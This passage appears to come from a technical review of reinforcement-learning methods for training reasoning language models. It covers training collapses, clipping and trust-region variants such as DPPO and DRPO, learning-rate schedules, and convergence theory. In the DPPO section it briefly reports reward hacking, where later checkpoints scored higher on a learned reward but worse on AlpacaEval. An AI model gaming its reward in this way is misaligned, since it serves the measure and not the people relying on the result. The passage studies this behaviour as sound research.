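| Length limit, tokens | 32,768, then 65,536 | 8,000, then 16,000 | up to 128,000 | 20,480 | 16,384, or 32,768 in a separate run | fixed maximum: broken by at least two |
| Prompt mix | general prompts added late in R1 | fifth task type added in run 3 | easy to hard, failures favoured | uniform results filtered out | mostly solved prompts removed | fixed J: broken by all but *DAPO* |
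| Optimiser | – | AdamW, restarted at resets | restarted every iteration | AdamW | AdamW | plain gradient ascent: broken by AdamW |

### Stalls and collapses

Khatri and colleagues link many collapses to truncation, where a response reaches the length limit before it is finished. In batches of 768 responses, training typically became unstable once 10–15% of responses were truncated, and performance did not recover without intervention. In ScaleRL's runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, the truncation rate stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training. A rising truncation rate is a useful warning sign, but it might be a symptom of a deteriorating policy as well as a cause.

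Their comparison includes a "DeepSeek" recipe that became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours. It used a clipping range of ε = 0.2 and no KL penalty, whereas DeepSeek's report gives ε = 10 for R1's first stage, a KL penalty and regular resets. The failure is therefore weak evidence about how DeepSeek's actual recipe would have performed. Another loss, GSPO, clips the ratio of the whole response, and several runs with it diverged midway. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint worked for the smaller model but not for Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model.

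NVIDIA's first run ended with a sharp fall in validation scores on programming problems. After a hard reset, scores rose again with the other settings unchanged. The later runs eventually reached a plateau, which Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, tried to break by drawing 512 responses per prompt instead of 16. They started from a ProRL model that had already had 3,000 training steps:

| Continued training | Maths | Code | Logic puzzles |
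|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 responses, 225 more steps | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 16 responses, 535 more steps | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 responses, 191 more steps | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

They describe the run with 16 responses as stagnating and degrading. Its maths and puzzle scores fell from their peaks, but all three final scores were above the starting point. At about equal computing time, the new recipe's advantage averaged only 0.33 percentage points over more than 10,000 problems. The difference is statistically clear and suggests that this network could improve beyond the plateau.

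### Which change made the difference

Liu, Lu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the number of responses per prompt. They support this with a formula for how one small update changes the total probability of correct tokens. Unsampled tokens can make the change negative, but this risk shrinks as the sample grows. The formula covers one update in one context and assumes a separate parameter for every token.

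*BroRL* also changed other settings. It increased the number of responses per gradient batch eightfold and raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size, a factor of about 2.8. When Khatri and colleagues varied the number of responses per prompt from 8 to 32 with the total batch fixed, their performance curves hardly changed. Larger total batches did raise final performance. The gain in *BroRL* may therefore come mainly from the bigger batch, though its 512 responses per prompt are far outside the range they tested.

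*DAPO* adds its techniques one at a time, keeping the earlier ones in place. On the 2024 AIME, plain GRPO scored 30. Ignoring truncated responses raised this to 36, the wider clipping interval to 38, a gradual length penalty to 41, equal weight for every token to 42 and the prompt filter to 50. Adding the techniques in a different order could give different increments. The smaller increments may also be noise, since the estimated final pass rate varied by up to 1.5 percentage points either way in three identical ScaleRL runs.

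ScaleRL shows that such effects depend on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues computed the output layer of their baseline in 32-bit arithmetic, the estimated final pass rate rose from 0.52 to 0.61, but removing this change from the finished recipe made little difference. They write in the main text that continuous generation mostly speeds up training, but in an appendix they list it among the few choices that affect final performance.

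Laboratories mostly publish runs that worked, which makes successful recipes look more reliable than they are. NVIDIA's developers also watched scores on parts of the 2024 AIME and other test sets to decide when to intervene, then reported final results on the same benchmarks. Such a report is good evidence that a recipe worked once, on one model with one set of prompts, while people supervised and could step in. It cannot show that the resets were necessary or that the final policy was close to the best attainable.

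### Why a levelling curve is not a convergence proof

Khatri and colleagues fit a curve to the pass rate R on held-out problems as a function of computing time C:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here R₀ is the starting level, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computing time at which the model has made half of the total gain, and B sets the steepness. For their largest run, they fitted the curve to data up to 50,000 GPU-hours and obtained A = 0.645. The run then followed the curve to 100,000 hours. This forecast is valuable for planning a run, but it is a fairly weak test of the ceiling, because on the fitted curve the second 50,000 hours add only about 5% of the total gain, or at most 0.03 in pass rate, and the margin of error for A is about 0.02.

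The estimated ceiling also depends on the formula. Pretraining researchers usually fit a power law, A − D/C^B, where D is a constant. On the same run, the power law gives a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted to the data from 1,500 to 50,000 hours, and 0.74 when fitted to the data from 5,000 to 50,000 hours. Khatri and colleagues prefer their own curve because it gives 0.645 for both ranges, which agrees with the longer run. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares Khatri and colleagues' curve with a straight line in log C, which has no ceiling. Both fit the training data with an average R² above 0.99, since the plateau usually appears only late in training.

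Even a correctly estimated ceiling depends on the training recipe. ScaleRL's ceiling was 0.61 with batches of 768 responses and 0.645 with batches of 2,048. Batch size does not alter the reward, the problems or the policies the network can represent, so a run that levels off at 0.61 has not reached the optimum. A convergence proof has to bound the distance to J_max, which does not appear in the fitted formula. In the earlier REINFORCE example, with its reward gap of 0.05, a curve fitted to the long plateau would put the ceiling at about 0.95, although the best attainable reward is 1.

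## Controlled experiments on trust regions and schedules

Large training runs change many settings together, so they rarely show which theoretical assumption mattered. Smaller experiments can hold most of the recipe fixed and vary one part. In an early example, *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that PPO's clipping does not by itself enforce a trust region in simulated control tasks. In the same year, Wang, He and Tan proposed *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, a variant that, as Yao and colleagues describe it, uses KL to decide when to clip and then pushes the policy back. Language models add two difficulties: a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, most of them very improbable, and separate programs for generation and training.

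### What a sampled ratio measures

PPO's one-sample estimate of total variation is right on average but very noisy. Yao and colleagues show that the variance of |ρ − 1| is the chi-squared divergence minus four times the squared total variation. In the earlier three-token example, |ρ − 1| has a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.42. Nearly all of the variance comes from the rarest token, whose ratio is 3.

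Improbable tokens are common. When Yao and colleagues sampled from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model, 7.8% of the tokens had a probability of 0.01 or less, or about 320 tokens in a 4,096-token response. Qi and colleagues compared the probabilities that the generation and training programs computed with identical model weights. The ratios between the two programs' probabilities varied widely for improbable tokens, although the total variation between the distributions stayed small. Clipping can therefore block a rare token's update because of rounding differences alone.

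Their alternative, divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), drops a token's gradient only if two conditions hold: the update would push ρ further from 1, and the estimated divergence between μ and π in that context exceeds a threshold δ. It has two ways to estimate the divergence. The binary estimate merges all tokens except the sampled one, so for total variation it is simply |π(a) − μ(a)|. The top-K estimate keeps the 20 most probable tokens and the sampled one, and merges the rest. (The generation software returns at most 20 probabilities.)

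The top-K version is close to exact. For total variation, its error is at most the average of the total probabilities that the two policies give the merged tokens. In one run, the top 20 tokens held 99.4% of the probability at the start and 99.9% after 100 steps. The binary estimate can miss half of the divergence, as in the earlier example with four equally likely tokens.

Qi and colleagues motivate the mask with their improvement bound for responses of bounded length. They usually set the total variation threshold to 0.15 or 0.2. Even if the mask kept total variation within 0.15 in every context, the penalty in the bound would be 2.9 million for 8,000 tokens and rewards of 0 or 1. The bound is a reason to limit divergence from the rollout policy, but not a reason to expect a limit of this size to work.

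### Which updates cause collapse

For their stability tests, Qi and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 1,460 maths problems, all of which the initial model could solve some of the time. The best attainable reward is therefore known to be 1, whereas the maximum is rarely known in a training run. Each round used 64 problems, 8 responses per problem and 4 gradient steps.

In some of the algorithms, the training program recomputes the probabilities of the sampled tokens before the first update. The mask then measures movement from these recomputed values, so its measurement excludes the numerical mismatch between the training program and the program that sampled the tokens.

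| Algorithm | Token gradients dropped | Movement measured from | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level importance weights | none | – | collapse |
| The same, weights capped at 3 | none | – | earlier collapse |
| MiniRL | ratio outside 0.8 to 1.28, moving away | recomputed policy | collapse |
| DPPO | KL above 0.05 or total variation above 0.15, moving away | rollout policy | nearly perfect reward |
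| DPPO with KL, re-anchored | as above | recomputed policy | collapse |
| Minimal mask | negative advantage, probability down by at least 0.5 | rollout policy | stable |
| Looser minimal mask | negative advantage, probability down by at least 0.8 | rollout policy | collapse |
| Minimal mask, re-anchored | negative advantage, probability down by at least 0.5 | recomputed policy | collapse |

The comparison between the two versions of DPPO is the cleanest test of the theory, because only the reference point differs. Training is stable when the reference is the policy that generated the data and collapses when the reference is recomputed. This agrees with the improvement theorems, which compare the new policy with the one that generated the data. Using that policy as the reference also removes the recomputation, which Qi and colleagues estimate saves about 25% of training compute.

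The minimal mask is harder to reconcile with the bound. It affects at most 0.5% of updates and puts no limit on tokens with positive advantages, yet it prevents collapse. A theorem that depends on the largest divergence in any context would give no guarantee for this run. Collapse seems to depend on whether training keeps pushing down tokens in wrong answers after their probability has already fallen by half or more. Qi and colleagues suggest that these updates damage knowledge the model acquired earlier, but do not test that explanation.

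Gradient noise from huge ratios cannot be the cause here. If a token's probability has fallen by at least 0.5, its ratio is at most 0.5, so importance weighting shrinks its gradient. Because that ratio is below 0.8, ordinary clipping at 0.8 would also drop all these updates if it measured movement from the rollout policy. The minimal-mask experiment is therefore strong evidence for using the rollout policy as the reference point, but it does not show that probability shifts are a better test than ratios.

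Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO and removed the clipping limits only for tokens whose rollout probability was below 0.1. Removing both the upper and lower limits worked best and made training substantially faster. Removing only the upper limit brought little benefit, while removing only the lower one gave fast early progress, followed by a decline as the policy lost variety. The tokens clipped most often included digits and words such as "Wait", "Since" and "Thus", which often begin a step of reasoning. These results support the claim that ratio clipping limits learning from rare but useful tokens, without relying on the improvement bound.

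### Larger models and low-rank adapters

The larger tests used about 13,000 maths problems from the DAPO dataset and five configurations: Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with and without router replay, the same base model with low-rank adapters, the reasoning model Qwen3-30B-A3B, and Qwen3-8B-Base. With router replay, the training program sends each token to the same subnetworks that the generation program used. The baselines were GRPO with a clipping interval of 0.8 to 1.27 and CISPO, which never drops a gradient. Qi and colleagues report learning curves on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, with 32 answers per problem, but do not state how many random seeds they used.

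DPPO finished ahead in all five comparisons. CISPO collapsed on the base model without router replay, and GRPO collapsed on the reasoning model. DPPO without router replay also beat both baselines even when they used it, although router replay is meant to remove the mismatch at its source.

Low-rank adapters freeze the original weights and train small matrices added to them, here of rank 32. This restricts the directions in which the weights can move, but it did not by itself keep the two policies close. With CISPO, the gap between them still fluctuated noticeably, as did response length and AIME scores. The adapter run also used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁶, smaller batches and a shorter length limit, so it provides little evidence of how adapters compare with full training.

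The more likely explanation for why DPPO works is that its binary and top-K estimates both stop blocking rare tokens while still blocking large drops in common ones. Two further results count against the other explanation, that DPPO works because it tracks the true divergence closely. The top-K estimate is far more accurate than the binary one but performed no better. Performance also hardly changed when the total variation threshold rose from 0.10 to 0.20, which would quadruple the penalty in the improvement bound. The first explanation also fits the experiment by Cai and colleagues, in which changing the estimate helped more than changing the divergence.

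DPPO also optimised a learned reward faster than GRPO when Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 against a reward model. It reached a reward of 51.3 after 150 steps and 70.3 after 450, compared with 36.7 and 45.2 for GRPO. The checkpoint from step 150 had a length-corrected win rate of 80.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended answers, compared with 77.1% for GRPO's and 59.4% for the initial model. Later checkpoints had higher rewards but lower AlpacaEval scores, which Qi and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. The improvement theorems concern only the reward being optimised, so such a decline would not contradict them.

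### Replacing the mask with a penalty

A mask stops a token from moving further out but does nothing to bring it back. It also switches the gradient off abruptly at the threshold. Yao and colleagues, several of whom also worked on DPPO, replace it with a quadratic penalty and maximise

E_μ[Σₜ ρₜAₜ − (|Aₜ|/2δ) μₜ(ρₜ − 1)²],

where μₜ is the rollout probability of the sampled token. Let d be the absolute change in that token's probability. The penalty multiplies the usual gradient by 1 − d/δ if the update moves the token away from μ, and by 1 + d/δ if it moves the token back. At d = δ the outward gradient vanishes, and beyond that it reverses. They call the method divergence regularised policy optimisation (DRPO).

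The experiments compared DRPO with GRPO, DPPO, an unconstrained surrogate and SPO, which has the same kind of penalty on the ratio. The six settings covered Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, the 1.5-billion-parameter model from the stability tests, and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base at three levels of numerical precision. Training used the same two sources of maths problems as before, and each AIME score averaged 16 answers per problem. DRPO matched or beat the best baseline in every setting. GRPO and SPO were generally unstable, especially in the 8-bit settings, where rounding errors are larger.

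The paper gives the threshold as δ = 12.5, which cannot be right if δ is a change in probability. Since d never exceeds 1, the multiplier would always lie between 0.92 and 1.08 and the gradient would never reverse. DRPO would then be almost identical to the unconstrained surrogate, yet the surrogate's accuracy dropped during training in three of the six settings, including a drop from 0.25 to 0.17 on Qwen3-4B-Base. The value 12.5 is more likely to be the strength of the penalty. If it stands for 1/δ, the boundary is at a probability shift of 0.08. Reproducing the result would require checking the code.

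Training held up without a trust region in half of these runs, although Qi and colleagues conclude that one is essential even at small learning rates. Some runs were short, with only 110 steps for the largest model, so training might have collapsed later. On present evidence, a trust region is a useful safeguard, but not every run needs one.

Tuning explains part of DRPO's advantage over DPPO. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base at normal precision, DPPO did best with a threshold of 0.15 but still trailed DRPO. With 8-bit arithmetic in both programs, DPPO did best with a threshold of 0.6 and performed about as well as DRPO. No theorem predicts this fourfold difference in thresholds. Rounding errors in the 8-bit setting may move some tokens past a threshold of 0.15, causing the mask to discard useful updates. The main evidence for DRPO is therefore that one setting worked across the experiments. The paper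 used the same value, 12.5, for SPO and reports no separate tuning for it, although a ratio and a probability are on different scales.

The ablations are more informative about the theory. The factor |Aₜ| keeps the boundary at the same place for every token, but it also means the penalty is not a divergence. Without it, the average penalty would be the squared Euclidean distance between the two next-token distributions, one of the distances for which Shani and colleagues proved convergence in the tabular case. Removing the factor made training less stable and reduced accuracy. A plain KL penalty, the form closest to TRPO's theory, did worse than DRPO in all six settings.

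Yao and colleagues attribute this to the gradients. With a KL penalty, the point at which the penalty cancels the reward gradient depends on the token's ratio, so KL brings back the sensitivity to rare tokens. A total variation penalty multiplies the gradient by one of two constants, however far the token has moved. In these experiments, the penalty's effect on each sampled token mattered more than which divergence it represented on average, although the convergence proofs use that average.

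### Predicting whether an update moves the policy away

DPPO's mask still looks at the sampled token alone to decide whether an update moves the policy outwards. This can be wrong, because raising one token's probability lowers the others. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL*, calculate how KL(μ‖π) changes when a small gradient step raises the log-probability of the sampled token k:

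change ∝ (π_k − μ_k) + Σᵢ πᵢ(μᵢ − πᵢ).

The first term has the same sign as ρ − 1, so it covers everything PPO and DPPO check. The second term captures the effect on the rest of the vocabulary. If the advantage is negative, the step reverses and the sign flips.

Suppose there are three tokens, and the policy has moved from probabilities of 0.50, 0.05 and 0.45 to 0.80, 0.06 and 0.14. The second token is sampled and has a positive advantage. Its ratio is 1.2, so DPPO treats a further increase as a move away from the original probabilities and blocks it. But the formula gives 0.01 − 0.197 = −0.187, so the update would reduce the divergence, because raising the second token's probability takes probability mainly from the first, which had risen too far.

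The two rules always agree under the binary estimate, because merging the other tokens removes the information that the second term needs. Zhou and colleagues therefore used the top-K estimate of KL with 20 tokens. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen3-8B-Base and two 8-bit versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on about 13,000 DAPO problems. The new rule improved on DPPO in all four settings, while GRPO was unstable and collapsed in both 30B settings. Every method did worse with a KL threshold of 0.05 than with 0.15. Qi and colleagues had found little difference across that range when they tested Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. This contrast again suggests that the best threshold depends on the setting.

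They also tested the prediction itself with 61 random seeds. For each seed, they generated 1,024 responses, applied one update under each rule and measured the divergence before and after. On average, 1,435 tokens were outside the trust region, and the two rules treated only 82 of them differently. Among the tokens treated differently, 36.9% of those DPPO's rule kept moved further out, compared with 34.2% of those the new rule kept. The new rule had the lower rate for 38 of the 61 seeds, but if the rules were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 7% of the time.

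These figures also show that the prediction is weak. Among the disputed tokens, DPPO's rule kept exactly those for which the formula predicted a rise in divergence, yet divergence rose for only 37% of them. Zhou and colleagues point out that each token's probabilities also depend on the gradients of all the other tokens in the batch. That influence apparently outweighs the token's own gradient in most of the disputed cases. The derivation is correct for one token with its own logits, but in a transformer all tokens share the same weights. Changing about 6% of the masking decisions, with so little gain in accuracy, seems unlikely to produce a clear improvement in training. The 61 seeds were used for the token comparison, not the training curves, so run-to-run variation remains a possible explanation for any improvement in those curves.

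### Lowering the learning rate instead

All of these methods kept the learning rate constant, but Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) changed it in *Beyond Precision*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 DAPO problems, with 64 problems per batch, 16 responses per problem and a limit of 8,192 tokens. They used each batch for a single gradient step, so the difference between the rollout policy and the trained policy came from the software, not from staleness. They do not state the number of seeds.

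At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, validation accuracy collapsed near step 300. At the same time, the gradient grew and the gap between the log-probabilities that the two programs assigned to the same responses widened sharply. At 10⁻⁷ the gap stayed small and accuracy kept improving, with a sudden jump around step 1,500. If the gap were only background rounding error, the learning rate should not affect it. Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that large updates move the weights into regions where small numerical differences have large effects.

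The slower run would need 3,000 steps to reach the cumulative learning rate at which the first run collapsed. Only a run well past that point could show that the lower rate prevents the collapse rather than just delaying it.

Zhang and colleagues tested importance sampling, the usual remedy, with weights for single tokens and for whole responses, and either capped large weights or discarded the samples that had them. Most versions delayed the collapse but ended in a worse one. Only capped token-level weights prevented it. Switching from the BF16 number format to the more precise FP16, a fix that Qi and several co-authors had proposed in 2025, did not prevent it.

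The result for capped weights conflicts with the stability tests of Qi and colleagues, in which capping made the collapse come sooner. The two experiments used different models, different caps (2 and 3) and different numbers of gradient steps per batch (one and four). The number of steps may be the important difference. With a single step, the weights correct only for rounding, so capping them distorts little. After several steps, a large weight can also reflect real learning on a rare token. Neither group tested this explanation, but a run that varied only the number of steps per batch could settle it.

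Zhang and colleagues then used response length to decide when to lower the learning rate. They found it more useful than the number of passes through the data, since training on a quarter of the problems led to collapse slightly later than training on all of them. Response length jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 within a few steps, near step 110 for the 4B model and step 90 for Qwen3-8B-Base. They multiply the step number of the jump by about 1.8 to set an interval, then halve the learning rate after each interval, down to a floor of 10⁻⁷.

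| Model | Length jump | Interval between halvings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | step 110 | 125 | stable |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | step 110 | 204 | stable, slightly better |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | step 110 | 250 | later collapse |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | step 90 | 100 | no significant loss from early decay |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | step 90 | 160 | best |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | step 90 | 204 | AIME 2024 score declined |

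The rule also stabilised training in FP16 and in a run where discarding samples had failed, and it improved accuracy further when added to capped weights. These results are good evidence that a lower learning rate late in training helps with this recipe. The factor of 1.8 is much less certain, because it comes from two related models and six preset intervals.

The theoretical argument has two parts that do not quite fit together. The first bounds the error in the gradient when one program generates the responses and another trains on them. With rewards of 0 or 1, the error is at most 2BΔT², where B limits the gradient of a token's log-probability, Δ is the largest total variation between the two programs in any context, and T is the response length in tokens. If responses become three to four times as long, the bound grows by a factor of 9 to 16. But the two gradients can never differ by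 more than 2BT, so the bound improves on this limit only if Δ is below 1/T, or about 0.00012 at 8,192 tokens.

The second part is the standard expansion of J for one gradient step. Useful progress is proportional to the learning rate η, while the harm from random noise is proportional to η², so a smaller η improves the balance between them. The harm from a systematic error in the gradient is also proportional to η. A lower learning rate therefore mainly suppresses random noise rather than the systematic error described in the first part.

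Suk and Duan's step-size threshold fits the schedule better, at least in direction. It requires a learning rate three to four times lower when responses become three to four times longer. But the 4B run continued for almost 200 steps after the jump before it collapsed, so either the original rate had some margin below the threshold or the damage builds up slowly. The floor on the learning rate also matters for theory, because without it repeated halving would give step sizes with a finite sum, and training could stall short of the optimum, as in the earlier two-response example.

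### A schedule for combining token ratios

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hölder Policy Optimisation*, schedule a setting that most algorithms keep fixed, the way in which the token ratios of a response combine into one number. They use the Hölder mean with exponent p:

ρ_p = ((ρ₁ᵖ + … + ρ_Tᵖ)/T)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average used in GRPO, and as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean used in GSPO. Clipping then applies to ρ_p. In the gradient, each token receives a weight proportional to its ratio raised to the power p. For four tokens with ratios of 0.5, 1, 1 and 2:

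| p | Combined ratio | Weight of the token with ratio 0.5 | Weight of the token with ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1.125 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −2 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

The schedule lowers p linearly from 2 to −2 during training. The aim is to learn quickly at first from a few tokens whose probability is rising, then to take steadier steps.

Three theorems support this reasoning. The first shows that the weights are most evenly spread at p = 0 and become more concentrated as p moves away from 0 in either direction. The second gives an upper bound on the gradient variance that is proportional to the average of A²ρ_p² and increases with p. The third shows that, compared with a fixed p between its endpoints, the schedule gives more weight early on to a token with an unusually high ratio and has a lower variance bound at the end.

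These results describe the gradient at a given policy. None of them shows that expected reward rises, that training converges, or that a schedule beats every fixed p. The third theorem would hold for any path from 2 to −2, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of which path is best.

The exponent p may also have little effect. Right after generation, every ratio is 1 apart from numerical mismatch, so all values of p give the same gradient. p starts to matter only in the later of the eight updates on each batch. If the logarithms of the token ratios had a standard deviation of 0.05, for example, lowering p from 2 to −2 would reduce the variance bound by only about 1%.

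For the main experiment, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 8,523 problems from the MATH dataset, with 8 responses of at most 3,000 tokens per problem. The schedule averaged 54.9 on five sets of maths problems, against 51.2 for GRPO, 52.6 for the best fixed p and 54.2 for PMPO, a method that chooses an exponent between 0 and 1 for each response.

They also ran schedules with other shapes, and each shape in the opposite direction:

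| Shape | p falls from 2 to −2 | p rises from −2 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54.9 | 52.6 |
| Sinusoidal | 52.4 | 53.1 |
| Square | 51.3 | 51.4 |
| Cubic | 51.1 | 51.4 |

The headline result comes from the best of eight schedules. Falling schedules did not do better in general, though they should have if the theoretical explanation were right. For three of the four shapes, the rising schedule scored slightly higher, and the averages of the two columns, 52.4 and 52.1, are almost equal.

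The test sets are small, and each model gave one answer per problem. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so the reported peak at p = 3 represents 14 correct answers, compared with 13 for p = 2 and 12 for GRPO. The linear schedule's 2.3-point lead over a fixed p of 0 comes almost entirely from AMC, another competition set, where it answered nine more of the 83 problems correctly. Identical ScaleRL runs varied enough that differences of one or two points between schedules are weak evidence.

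The falling linear schedule did beat GRPO on other models, by 66.4 to 59.3 on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 50.9 to 43.9 on Qwen3-4B-Base and 56.9 to 48.0 on Qwen3-8B-Base. The two Qwen3 comparisons may not be fair, because the test sets appear to differ. The baselines' scores are all multiples of 1/27 on the 2025 AIME and of 1/40 on AMC, but the new method's scores on the 4B model, 30.0 and 60.2, fit test sets of 30 and 83 problems.

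On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct succeeded 93.8% of the time after training with a schedule from 1 to −1, compared with 87.5% for the schedule from 2 to −2 and 72.8% for GRPO. These larger gains suggest that changing how token ratios combine can help. But Chen and colleagues ran only falling schedules on ALFWorld and chose the range to suit the task. A fixed geometric mean with token-level clipping reached 85.9%, so most of the improvement over GRPO did not require a schedule.

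## What a theorem covering changing schedules would have to show

One idealised algorithm has an exact solution for any schedule of penalty strengths. Dropping the algorithm's assumptions one at a time shows where a proof for real training would need new arguments.

### The case that can be solved

Take the scheme of Huang and colleagues, with a reference reset in every round, and suppose that every round reaches its target exactly. Let the penalty strength 1/ηₜ vary from round to round. Each round multiplies the probability of response y by exp(ηₜ r(x, y)) and rescales, so after T rounds

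π_T(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) exp(S r(x, y)), with S = η₁ + … + η_T.

The schedule affects the final policy only through S, the total exposure to the reward. Huang and colleagues state this formula for a constant η, but their proof handles one round at a time and also works when η varies.

The formula also bounds the remaining gap. A single round from the base model with η = S would give the same final policy, which therefore maximises J(π) − KL(π‖π_base)/S. Compare it with the base model after removing every response that is not optimal. That policy earns J_max, and its KL from the base model is at most log C, where C is the base model's response coverage. Hence

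J_max − J(π_T) ≤ log C / S.

If the base model solves every prompt 5% of the time, C is 20 and log C is about 3.0. The bound then guarantees a gap of 0.01 once S reaches about 300. If rewards are 0 or 1, each round adds exactly ηₜ to the log-odds of success. The log-odds have to rise from −2.94 to 4.60, so an S of 7.5 is enough. The bound requires 40 times as much because it also covers rewards that differ only slightly. The worst case for this base model is a reward difference of about 0.017 between the optimal responses and all others, which requires an S of about 152.

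A schedule converges if and only if its sum, S, grows without limit. With ηₜ = 1, ½, ¼, …, S never exceeds 2 and the success rate stalls at 0.28. With ηₜ = 1/t, the success rate reaches 0.99 after about 1,060 rounds, but reaching S = 300 would take about 10¹³⁰ rounds.

A simulation by Huang and colleagues agrees with the formula. It has one prompt and 102 responses, with rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0. The base model gives the best response a probability of 1/16 and the second best 1/3. According to the formula, expected reward should reach 0.99 at S = 23.1, which falls in the 30th round for their η of 0.78. Their run took 100 exact gradient steps per round and reached 0.99 at step 2,911, also in the 30th round.

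### Fixed references and other divergences

If the reference stays at the base model, the exact solution of round t is π_base exp(ηₜr), rescaled, so the final policy depends only on the last round's penalty. With a chi-squared penalty and reference resets, it depends on the penalty in every round, as well as the order and number of rounds. The table gives the final success rate for three schedules with the same sum, each starting from a 5% success rate.

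| ηₜ in successive rounds | KL, reference reset | KL, fixed reference | Chi-squared, reference reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1, 2, 4 | 0.990 | 0.742 | 0.460 |
| 4, 2, 1, 0.5 | 0.990 | 0.080 | 0.425 |
| 7.5 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.228 |

With a fixed reference, a changing penalty makes the optimiser chase a moving solution. Sahu, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *Adapt or Forget*, study this kind of tracking for general losses. For stochastic gradient descent they quote an earlier bound. If the best weights move a distance v at every step, the squared distance between the actual and the best weights settles at a level of order

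2v²/(αμ)² + dσ²α/μ,

leaving out logarithmic terms. Here α is the learning rate, d the number of weights and σ the size of the gradient noise, while μ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards. Halving the learning rate halves the noise term but quadruples the lag term.

In the linear softmax model of Huang and colleagues, the best weights are the base weights plus ηₜ times a fixed vector, so v is small when the penalty changes slowly. The difficulty is keeping the curvature μ above a positive constant throughout. With two responses, the curvature at the solution is p(1 − p)/η, where p is the probability of one of them. At a given η, it is 25 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5, which makes the lag term about 600 times larger. A usable theorem would need a tracking argument that still holds when the loss flattens as training succeeds.

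The chi-squared updates fail to combine for a different reason. An update with a KL penalty adds ηₜr to the log probability, apart from a constant, so the order of the updates doesn't matter. Updates with other Bregman divergences similarly add ηₜr to some fixed function of the probability, as long as no probability reaches zero. Chi-squared is not a Bregman divergence. Its update multiplies each probability by 1 + (ηₜ/2)(r − mean reward), and the mean changes from round to round. If the factor would be negative, the update sets the probability to zero, and no later round can restore it.

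A proof for resets with an f-divergence other than KL could not rely on KL terms cancelling between rounds, so it would need a different quantity that decreases in every round. A proof for Kimi's mean-reward shortcut would also need such a quantity, because the shortcut implicitly adds a chi-squared penalty.

### Rewards and prompts that change

If round t uses its own reward rₜ, the exponent becomes η₁r₁ + … + η_T r_T, so the policy approaches the optimum of a weighted average of all past rewards, not of the current reward.

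Suppose two responses start with equal probability, and an early reward model gives the first a reward of 1 and the second 0. After 300 rounds with η = 1, the log-odds in favour of the first are 300. If developers then switch to a reward model with the opposite preference, the policy needs another 300 rounds to return to even odds. Expected reward stays near zero for almost all of that time and then rises abruptly. Training on samples would be worse, because the policy would never produce the second response and so could not learn that it is now better.

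A second KL penalty, towards the base model, gradually reduces the influence of old rewards. If it makes up a share λ of the total KL penalty, each round multiplies that influence by 1 − λ. But it also limits the exposure to any one reward to η/λ. With λ = 0.01 and η = 1, that limit is 100, and the bound on the gap cannot fall below 0.03 for the base model with 5% success.

*Dynamic regret* measures an algorithm's total loss against that of a comparison solution that may change over time. *Dynamic Regret via Discounted-to-Dynamic Reduction* (2026) bounds it using results that give older losses less weight, which may help in analysing fading rewards. But its guarantees for non-convex problems concern stationary points, and a policy that never produces the newly preferred response can be nearly stationary.

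A changed prompt mix has a milder effect if the policy is a table. The exact update treats every prompt separately, so it depends on whether a round includes a prompt but not on the prompt's weight in the mix. Each prompt x has an exposure S(x), the sum of ηₜ over the rounds that included it. Suppose a filter permanently removes prompts once their success rate reaches 0.9, as in ScaleRL. A prompt that started at a success rate of 0.05 is then removed when its exposure reaches about 5.1, and its gap stays at 0.1 however long training lasts.

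In a transformer, training on other prompts can raise or lower that success rate, and once a prompt has left the mix, neither the reward nor the penalty applies to it. The theorem would still need a bound on this interference between prompts.

GRPO also changes the reward by dividing it by the standard deviation σₜ(x), so a prompt's exposure becomes a sum of ηₜ/σₜ(x). The division multiplies a round's exposure by 4.6 at a success rate of 5% and by 2 at 50%. Huang and colleagues show that the linear softmax policy class contains every target only if the reward is linear in the features, apart from a constant for each prompt. Dividing by a different number for each prompt generally breaks that linearity, which is a problem for the linear softmax proofs.

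### Rounds that stop early

Real rounds end before they reach their target. In the simulation described above, Huang and colleagues also tried fewer gradient steps per round. With 10 steps instead of 100, expected reward reached 0.99 after 520 steps, or 52 rounds. Those rounds had a total nominal exposure of 40.6, but the formula requires only 23.1, so they delivered roughly 57% of their nominal exposure. In this example, less accurate rounds delivered less exposure but took much less computation.

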